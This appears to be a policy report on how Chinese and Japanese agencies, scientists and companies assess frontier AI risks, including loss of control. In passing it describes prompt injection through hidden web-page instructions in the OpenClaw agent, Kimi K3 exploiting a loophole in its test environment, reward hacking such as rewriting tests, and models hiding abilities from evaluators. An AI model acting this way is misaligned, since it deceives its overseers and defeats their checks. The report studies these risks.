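In a November 2025 study, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) still rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. CAICT is a government think tank under the industry ministry that helps write national standards and runs safety tests. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and other factors. The study also discussed "frontier risks", namely models that resist alignment (efforts to make them behave as intended) and models that develop self-awareness. *AI Safety in China* notes that the study included CAICT's first full set of security results for coding models.

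CAICT's ranking is reasonable if likelihood matters a lot. But a risk that is unlikely this year may take years to prepare for, so a government that waits until the danger is near may start too late.

The academy's published tests had become narrower. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter *ChinAI*, notes that the first round in April 2024 included questions on a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or made-up answers. CAICT's governance report for 2025 also gave only hallucination results, with rates above 10% for all 15 models. These results can help a company choose a chatbot, but a government can't use them to judge whether a model might resist its operators.

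In February 2026, CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results from it covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. *AI Safety in China* reports that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, so it is unclear when CAICT will publish results on the gravest risks.

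CAC also warned about loss of control and AI-aided biology that September. Its warnings made the headline of Concordia AI's September 10 briefing, four days before version 3.0 came out. The same week, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers about human extinction had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

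Official concern has grown, at least in what agencies write and plan to test. The evidence does not show that the government as a whole moved loss of control from low priority to high, because CAICT and CAC are different bodies and CAC has not published a comparable ranking. The timing before a summit is also a reason for some caution, but the change is broader than diplomacy would require. TC260 added detailed descriptions of model misbehaviour to a document that Chinese regulators and companies use, and CAICT revised its tests months before the summit. The tests that companies must pass have changed much less.

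### The OpenClaw warnings

Chinese agencies can react quickly to concrete dangers, as they did with OpenClaw. People install this open-source agent software on their own computers to carry out tasks such as handling email or running programs. It became very popular in China in early 2026. On February 5 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the software into leaking data, that the agent might misread what its user wanted, and that some plugins were malicious.

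A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. "Lobster farming" is Chinese slang for running the software, and the phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 then drafted a practical guide that covers the software from installation to removal, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud companies that host it. According to *AI Safety in China*, the episode made agent safety a national policy concern and will probably speed up standards already in preparation.

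The warnings were mostly about ordinary computer security, with little about agents escaping human control. The two risks overlap, because an agent with too many permissions can do damage whether the cause is a hacker, a misunderstanding or the agent's own plan, and limiting permissions helps in all three cases. A later 90-page TC260 report on agents lists 11 threats and concentrates on near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China) interprets as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

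### Should the best models stay open?

Open-weight models are the hardest case for Chinese policy because they bring China the most influence, but it cannot take them back once released. On July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular web programming ranking. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) concludes that openness has suited both the industry and Beijing so far, but that limits may now be necessary.

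Open models do more for China than get other countries to rely on its technology. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, the China specialist Graham Webster argues that they also earn China goodwill. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they help spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries and widen the market for Chinese chips. Because officials allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that they did not consider any of the three releases an unacceptable risk.

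That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone in government had measured the risk. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, find that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models, track their spread or detect backdoors in foreign ones. They see no urgent need for regulation yet but think a jump in capability could change that quickly. They propose a permanent centre for assessing open models and three levels of risk. The lowest level would cover models that are weak or have restricted distribution. The middle level would cover models with both civilian and military uses whose spread can still be controlled, and the highest would cover models that would be seriously dangerous in the wrong hands.

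From June 2026 the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign access to China's best models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, October 1, 2026) predicted that the most powerful Chinese models would not stay freely downloadable.

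The proposal that followed on October 16 was milder. It would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would apply to companies that deploy a restricted model overseas but not to foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

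The exemption for online access fits that aim, since a company can monitor and ban users who come through its own servers. It fits equally well with a wish to keep valuable know-how at home while selling the service abroad. The licensing criteria will show which motive matters more. If officials ask for evidence about biological or cyber misuse before they allow the release of model weights, China will have its first real safety check on open release. If they ask only about trade secrets and strategic value, the controls will do little about catastrophic risk beyond any reduction that comes from keeping some models closed.

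### A worked example

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It wants to publish the weights for the whole world and run a chatbot for people in China. As of December 2026 it would face roughly these duties:

1. **Training.** The company needs no licence to train the model. It must obtain its data lawfully and respect the law on personal information. TC260's framework also has safety guidelines for developers, which it may follow or not.

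2. **Testing for dangerous abilities.** This is voluntary. The company can test whether the model helps with weapons, attacks networks or deceives its testers, and it can use CAICT's benchmark for some of this. No rule sets a level of danger above which it must keep the weights to itself.

3. **Launching the chatbot.** Here the binding rules begin. The company runs the tests in the chatbot standard, files the results with CAC's provincial office and waits for the regulator to test the model and accept the filing. It must also label AI-generated content.

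4. **Publishing the weights.** The 2023 regulation covers services to the Chinese public, so posting a file for download does not clearly require a filing. Export rules now add a step. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The company would therefore have to check whether its model contains any of the 23. The exemption for public technology may not help with a first release, because new weights are not public until somebody publishes them. Under the final rules it would probably apply for the simplified licence.

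5. **After release.** Another Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the weights has to file or register its own service with CAC. Users abroad are outside CAC's reach. If a researcher then discovers that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, CAC can order the Hangzhou company to fix its chatbot or shut it down, but the downloaded copies will go on working as before.

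## What do Chinese researchers and companies say and do about catastrophic risk?

Chinese law leaves testing for the gravest dangers to AI developers, so their views and those of the country's scientists matter a lot. Several of China's most senior AI scientists have publicly warned that people could lose control of AI, and a few think it could threaten humanity's survival. Others worry more about deepfakes and unreliable software. Companies used to publish very little about severe risks, but since late summer 2026 several have begun to test for them or limit what their models can do.

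### Who is worried, and about what

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and one of the most prominent scientists who fear a catastrophe. In 2024 he and other Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects this and many other warnings. In July 2025 Yao also signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which cites growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. The other signatories include Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025).

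Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, said in 2023 that a superintelligence might see people the way people see ants. He asked why it should be kind to humans if humans are unkind to other forms of life. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert best known for his work on China's internet censorship, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might eventually harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

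Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries and companies that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. It is unknown whether he told the Politburo the same.

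The views of Huang Tiejun of Peking University are harder to classify. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, and wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, notes that he never withdrew his support for the pause.

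In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, said that scientists had expected to lose control only when machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can fully explain or predict what neural networks do, which is a milder claim than people usually make about loss of control. His main worries were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress problems that customers face today.

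The clearest dismissals of AGI fears come from people who do not build models. Yang Jianlei, the Party theorist, considers talk of machines replacing humanity confused. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, is less dismissive. In September 2026 he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Huawei sells the chips that faster development would require. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes Xu and replies that acceleration is the wrong answer for both countries.

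### Why it matters who is listening

Logogram disputes the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI safety is a show for outsiders. Most of the remarks by Huang, Zhang and Zhou Bowen that the essay discusses appeared on Chinese platforms or at events in China, and nobody promoted them abroad. A warning in English might be meant to reassure foreigners or to earn a conference invitation, but those motives are much less likely for a speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience. These scientists are among the most authoritative voices on AI that Chinese readers with a moderate interest in the subject will hear.

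By this test, Yao's joint statements with foreign scientists are weaker evidence of opinion inside China than Huang's interviews. But experts speaking in Chinese aren't necessarily sincere either. They rarely contradict the Party in public, some repeat a message that officials have given them, and some may enjoy looking farsighted. Experts can speak most freely where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, as was long the case with loss of control.

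Another way to check these statements is to look at the research each institution funds. Zhou, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory has one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Huang has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but his institute, BAAI, produces little safety research.

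Individual researchers have their own reasons to hesitate about working on AI safety. A safety researcher surnamed Fu told Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai, that awareness of AI safety had grown "noticeably" among his colleagues within a year, but that they lacked funding and some assurance that the work wouldn't hold their careers back.

### The 2024 comparison with American experts

Wasil and Durgin examined whether experts in China and the United States describe the same dangers. They began with the Chinese term for AGI, used it to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched for public statements containing these terms. They prioritized statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. For the American side, they looked mainly at statements by politicians and testimony to Congress.

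Wasil and Durgin found experts in both China and the United States who worried about AGI, AI that rapidly improves itself and systems that escape human control. A paper by computer scientists at Peking University, for example, argued that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. The Chinese texts also discussed illegal political content, while the American ones discussed the new US AI Safety Institute. Wasil and Durgin described the Chinese scholars who feared for humanity's existence as an "influential minority".

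The method cannot show how large that minority was, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. A professor who had argued for years that AGI was a fantasy would not appear in their results. They say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely these risks are. The two samples also differ, since many of the Chinese quotations come from professors and many of the American ones from senators. The study is still good evidence that Chinese experts knew and used the main arguments about catastrophic risk by 2024.

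Since then, the warnings have extended to current AI systems and have also come from people closer to the state. The Shanghai Consensus says that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts at control. Earlier statements from the same series of dialogues mostly treated dangerous AI as a future problem. In July 2025, Yu Xiaohui, the head of the government think tank CAICT, warned of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. That autumn, according to AI Safety in China, an expert at a leading national security think tank named two great dangers, loss of control and the possibility that AI could lead the great powers to misjudge each other.

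### A network in place of an institute

When Wasil and Durgin wrote, China had no counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside an international AI summit in Paris. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace it to a small group of scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. After British and American officials created their institutes around the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Chinese experts with foreign contacts designed a body that could talk to those institutes and still suit China's politics.

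CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry, is a less obvious member because it has done little work on AI risk. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration or to advocate for industrial growth. The association's best-known figures are Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

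CnAISDA's relationship to the government was unclear at first. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under China's main economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that institutions had founded it "with the support of the government".

CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government at home. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models for dangerous abilities. Some of its members run their own tests, but that does not give them a regulator's powers. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. He sees little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that a bad result would affect whether the regulator approves the model. The laboratory also trains its own models,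 so it would be judging its competitors.

Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly so that China could join international discussions. This seems right for 2025, because an association without testing powers imposes no burden on Chinese companies. Triolo now thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, since China often spreads responsibility for a technology across several bodies. The Shanghai laboratory builds testing tools, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua work out which risks to test for, but this division of work among researchers does not establish who can stop a release.

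### Measuring the danger

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

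For each danger, a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. If a model crosses a yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The first tests covered 18 leading models, and none crossed a red line. The researchers later updated their results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) because they thought AI was changing too fast for the earlier results to remain valid.

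Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeats its tests to track changes over time. It covers Chinese and foreign models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score, which measures skills that could help someone cause harm, and a safety score, which measures how well it behaves, for instance by refusing harmful requests. The risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score, so a powerful model with good safeguards can have a lower index than a weaker one without them.

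In the 2025 results, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index recorded rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable, but their indices stayed low in all four areas. In cyberattacks, the indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply and then fell. A good safety score means less for an open-weight model, however, because users can remove the safeguards behind it.

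Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but those against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can write thousands of requests for malware and train the model to refuse them, but has no comparable list of the ways a model might deceive its operators. Regulators and customers are also more likely to notice a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb than a model that hides its abilities in a test.

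The summer update was more alarming. Risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI calls a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so part of the increase may come from changes in the tests, and simply adding it to the percentages for 2025 would be misleading.

In late 2025, CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and it rated two as high risk. These results led Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, to withdraw his claim that CAICT's tests had narrowed. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has since tested five leading open-weight models and reported that the basic building blocks of loss of control are already present and measurable.

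Concordia AI takes part in Chinese AI safety work as well as reporting on it. It helped write the Shanghai framework, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference and runs the platform that rates the companies. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus. It also publishes *State of AI Safety in China*, a regular survey of the country's policy, research and corporate practice, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. This position gives Concordia AI unusually good access, but also an interest in presenting the field as serious and growing. Its finding that safety against loss of control has stagnated is more persuasive because it goes against that interest. Its judgements that a particular speech or document is significant call for a little more caution.

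### What the companies promised

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely resembles the one that leading developers from several countries made in Seoul earlier that year. Signatories of both promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up security teams (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

CAICT and an industry alliance updated the Chinese pledge in July 2025. Five more companies had joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. The signatories now promised to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations and to take part in international safety discussions. But the new text did not define the "frontier" risks it mentioned, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. CAICT also published 43 common ways of carrying out the pledge, but these were too general to show what any one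 company was doing.

Conversations in Shanghai a year later suggest that the pledge had changed little. Graylin found that the leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules and seldom as a research goal of their own. Several people told him that American chip controls made this worse, because a company short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. This argument suits companies that want more chips, and they might not use extra chips for safety. But it has some basis, because thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power.

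*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

Companies outside China do not set a very high standard. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, asks outside experts to grade nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, but neither did America's xAI or France's Mistral. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

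### What changed in 2026

Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in stages. A developer that releases a model in stages can stop if early users discover something dangerous, but only until the weights are public. The review did not lead Zhipu to remove GLM-5.3's ability to build working attacks on Firefox.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October by reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had some reason for concern, because the American firm Frontier Security had reported that the earlier Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity trial. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so limiting the ability itself should work better than training the model to refuse. But this also makes the model less useful to defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the defenders used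 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after a closed American model had refused to help them. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have promoted open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them.

Tencent tried a similar approach with Hy4, released in November. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in the training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights together with system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and known risks. The main card is 81 pages long and includes evaluations of severe risks by independent testers. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before.

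DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. It has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing its task. A coding agent might, for example, rewrite the tests that its program is supposed to pass. In October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, and a recent paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix this regardless of catastrophic risk, because customers won't want to pay for an agent that cheats. But the work is also relevant to loss of control, since a model that learns to pass tests without doing the task is harder to supervise.

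ByteDance's new AI data and safety department ranks alongside the company's main model and product divisions, but it looks less important than its rank suggests. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and its tasks include finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Clean data can make a model safer, but none of these tasks involves testing whether the model could help build a weapon or resist its operators.

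Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. These steps may reflect caution, although leaders of Chinese laboratories had told Graylin in July that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons.

These measures are new and voluntary, so the companies could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie recently said that keeping the world safe from AI that improves itself will require international cooperation, yet Zhipu still wants its next model to train itself.

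## How does Japan weigh AI's promise against its risks?

Japan's government hopes AI will make up for a shrinking workforce and revive a stagnant economy, and it worries that the country uses too little AI. Japan's AI law encourages use and contains no fines. Since April 2026, American models that are exceptionally good at hacking have made officials more concerned about frontier AI, and the officials admit that Japan has little ability to test such models itself.

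### What the AI Promotion Act requires

In early 2024 the government signalled that it wanted strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law parliament passed on May 28, 2025 was much milder. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the law an "innovation-first" blueprint.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) is meant to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI, according to the official English text from Japanese Law Translation. Only one paragraph of its basic principles deals mainly with risk. That paragraph covers crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency. The Act does not mention catastrophic risk.

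The Act gives most of the duties to the government, which must draw up a basic plan, share computing facilities and data, train specialists and write guidelines that follow international norms. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that includes the whole cabinet. Companies that develop or use AI must "endeavor" to become more efficient through it and must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't. Foreign companies with AI business in Japan should expect the Act to cover them too, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*.

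Article 16 of the Act deals with harm. If pupils used an image app built on an American model to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, the government would have to analyse the cases and consider countermeasures, and it could advise the company to block the images. The article also allows "other necessary measures", but the Act doesn't let officials fine the company, order the app offline or demand access to the model, so they would need another law to force the company to act.

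### Two basic plans in seven months

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the first plan under the Act, was adopted by the cabinet on December 23, 2025. It promises to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It also acknowledges that people do not yet use AI much at home or at work, and that Japan invests less in it than some countries with smaller economies. The risks it lists include made-up answers, discrimination and cyberattacks.

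An earlier draft of the plan set a target of 50% of the population using AI, rising later to 80%, and sought almost $6.4 billion in private investment, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). The English text of the adopted plan contains none of these figures, which makes it harder to judge whether the plan is working.

Japan's government revised its basic plan for AI after only six months. The new version, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is dated July 14 and discusses the growing risk of cyberattacks. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they wrote about this risk.

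The second plan is still mostly about using AI. It focuses on "vertical AI", built for a single field such as shipbuilding or medicine, and "physical AI", which controls robots and vehicles. Ministers hope that Japanese factories and hospitals can supply data that foreign developers lack. They do not plan to make everything in Japan, but they want "AI Sovereignty", by which they mean that Japan can switch between suppliers and that other countries need Japanese technology.

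The new plan goes further than the first on severe risks. It adds preparations for terrorism that uses AI, including attacks with CBRN weapons or explosives. The government also worries about chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures and about agents that find a security flaw, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves. It promises to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act because of "highly capable frontier AI". That leaves room for binding rules later, though the plan proposes none for frontier developers.

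Neither plan mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. In the second plan, ministers note that AI can now help create AI, and they want people to remain responsible for decisions. But they discuss this mostly in terms of work, education and accountability, and do not consider what to do about a model that resists its operators.

### Do the reasons for light rules hold up?

Officials give several reasons for favouring promotion over strict regulation, and the figures support some of them better than others.

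Japan has a labour shortage. According to slides from July 2026 by the Cabinet Office (2026), the country outside Tokyo lost about 15 million working-age people in 30 years, or a fifth of the total. Over the same period, business investment stayed flat and real wages per person rose by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States. The slides cite an estimate by the research firm Mizuho that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people.

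In theory, that would replace most of the lost workers. But it is a forecast, and hours saved in a Tokyo insurance office do not staff a rural nursing home. A labour shortage is also a better argument for using AI than for regulating it lightly, just as an ageing country needs new medicines but still tests them.

Japan adopted AI slowly even though it had only voluntary AI guidelines before 2025, so strict AI rules cannot explain the slow adoption. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office names people's poor understanding of AI's benefits and risks as an obstacle. In its outline of the Act, the office says Japan needs a law because it is lagging behind and many citizens are concerned about AI. If worry keeps people from using AI, credible safety checks could speed up adoption.

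The government says that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment. This is weak evidence of the Act's effect, since the Act came fully into force only that September. The government is also adopting AI itself, and has given 180,000 public employees access to a generative AI service called GENAI.

No Japanese developer is at the frontier of AI, and officials fear that heavy rules would hold back companies trying to catch up. A shortage of money is a more obvious obstacle. The July slides cite a forecast that annual investment in data centres will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) in 2029. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has promised more than 1 trillion yen of public money for AI in the near term. The second plan includes a projection of about 100 trillion yen in public and private investment in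 vertical AI, physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040, most of it for semiconductors.

Light rules spare Japanese developers some paperwork, but they do not provide chips, electricity or engineers. Rules could also apply only to the most capable models. They would then fall almost entirely on foreign companies, which might offer their best models in Japan late or not at all.

Japan already has laws on privacy, copyright, crime and particular industries, and its regulators can act without waiting for a general AI law. The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 the Financial Services Agency urged banks to respond quickly to advanced models such as Mythos.

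The second plan also shows gaps in these laws. Officials are still working out who is liable when an AI agent causes damage, and whether they need new legislation to stop people copying others' voices. Parliament has changed the privacy law so that companies can share personal data without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development and similar statistical work. Companies that break the conditions will face penalties. Existing laws can be adapted, but privacy and copyright law do not require anyone to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

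### A safety institute with about 30 staff

The government founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States set up theirs. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body overseen by the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer SOMPO Holdings.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has mostly written guides and built tools for companies. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source evaluation tool. It has also published advice on handling AI incidents and tested models in several languages with foreign institutes. This work is useful to a company that wants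 to deploy a chatbot, but much less useful for judging whether a new frontier model is dangerous.

The government has been unusually frank about these limits. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of April 7 slides on strengthening the institute, acknowledges that J-AISI lacked the people and resources to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations. Contractors such as NEC had built a tool that J-AISI published under its own name. J-AISI did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. According to the slides, its foreign counterparts were testing frontier models before release.

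*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a paper from the economy ministry (METI), also blames a lack of staff and money. J-AISI had 31 staff, some of them part-time, and received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A year later the government set aside 8.8 billion yen (roughly $55 million) to strengthen it. Takaichi wants it to have 200 staff, as many as Britain's institute has. Under the April roadmap, it would have 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

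J-AISI also has trouble hiring. It says that civil service pay limits what it can offer scarce AI specialists, and that having many partner organisations slows its decisions. To grow faster, it has asked ministries to lend it 13 people for one or two years each, though they would take much of what they had learned with them when they left. Five would work on guidelines and related tasks for fields such as healthcare and robotics, and three on AI security and national security.

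J-AISI's small staff is only part of the problem. The same slides describe Japan's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of Britain and the United States, but they put the American centre's at about 30 people and $10 million in 2024. The American centre also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, which J-AISI lacked. Such agreements are much easier for a government to get when the leading laboratories are in its own country.

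The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. Its announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on evaluating models. The Cabinet Office's summary also mentions joint work on tools and benchmarks, but not access to unreleased models. In December 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to make J-AISI a body that developers around the world ask to test their models before launch. The second plan still treats such testing as an ability that Japan has to build.

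The April roadmap includes tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also lists the "implementation" of AGI among expected technical developments, on a timeline that ends in fiscal 2028. Some officials are evidently planning for AGI, even though the basic plans never mention it. But the roadmap contains no test for loss of control.

### How Mythos changed the discussion

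Japanese officials had reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking before Mythos. The April slides describe Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's Claude model in a spying campaign, with humans doing only 10% to 20% of the work.

Mythos made the problem urgent because it is very good at finding security flaws and Anthropic at first shared it only with selected, mostly American organisations, so Japan had to ask for access. After meeting US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on May 12, 2026, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the Japanese government and companies would get access within two weeks. On May 29 she said OpenAI had given some Japanese financial institutions its GPT-5.5 model to help prevent cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* (2026).

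This kind of access lets a bank find security flaws in its software before criminals do. A safety institute, by contrast, needs access before the model is released, and permission to test it for dangerous abilities. A bank that uses Mythos to check its payment system learns very little about whether Mythos would help someone make a pathogen.

The government has responded with a set of measures called Project YATA-Shield. Under it, agencies use frontier models to look for flaws in important government systems and warn the operators of critical infrastructure. New measures start in fields such as finance and then spread to others. Within the project, J-AISI gathers information on models' hacking abilities and evaluates them. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms* reported that Japan would also ask American companies to share the flaws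 their models find, amid a surge in cyberattacks.

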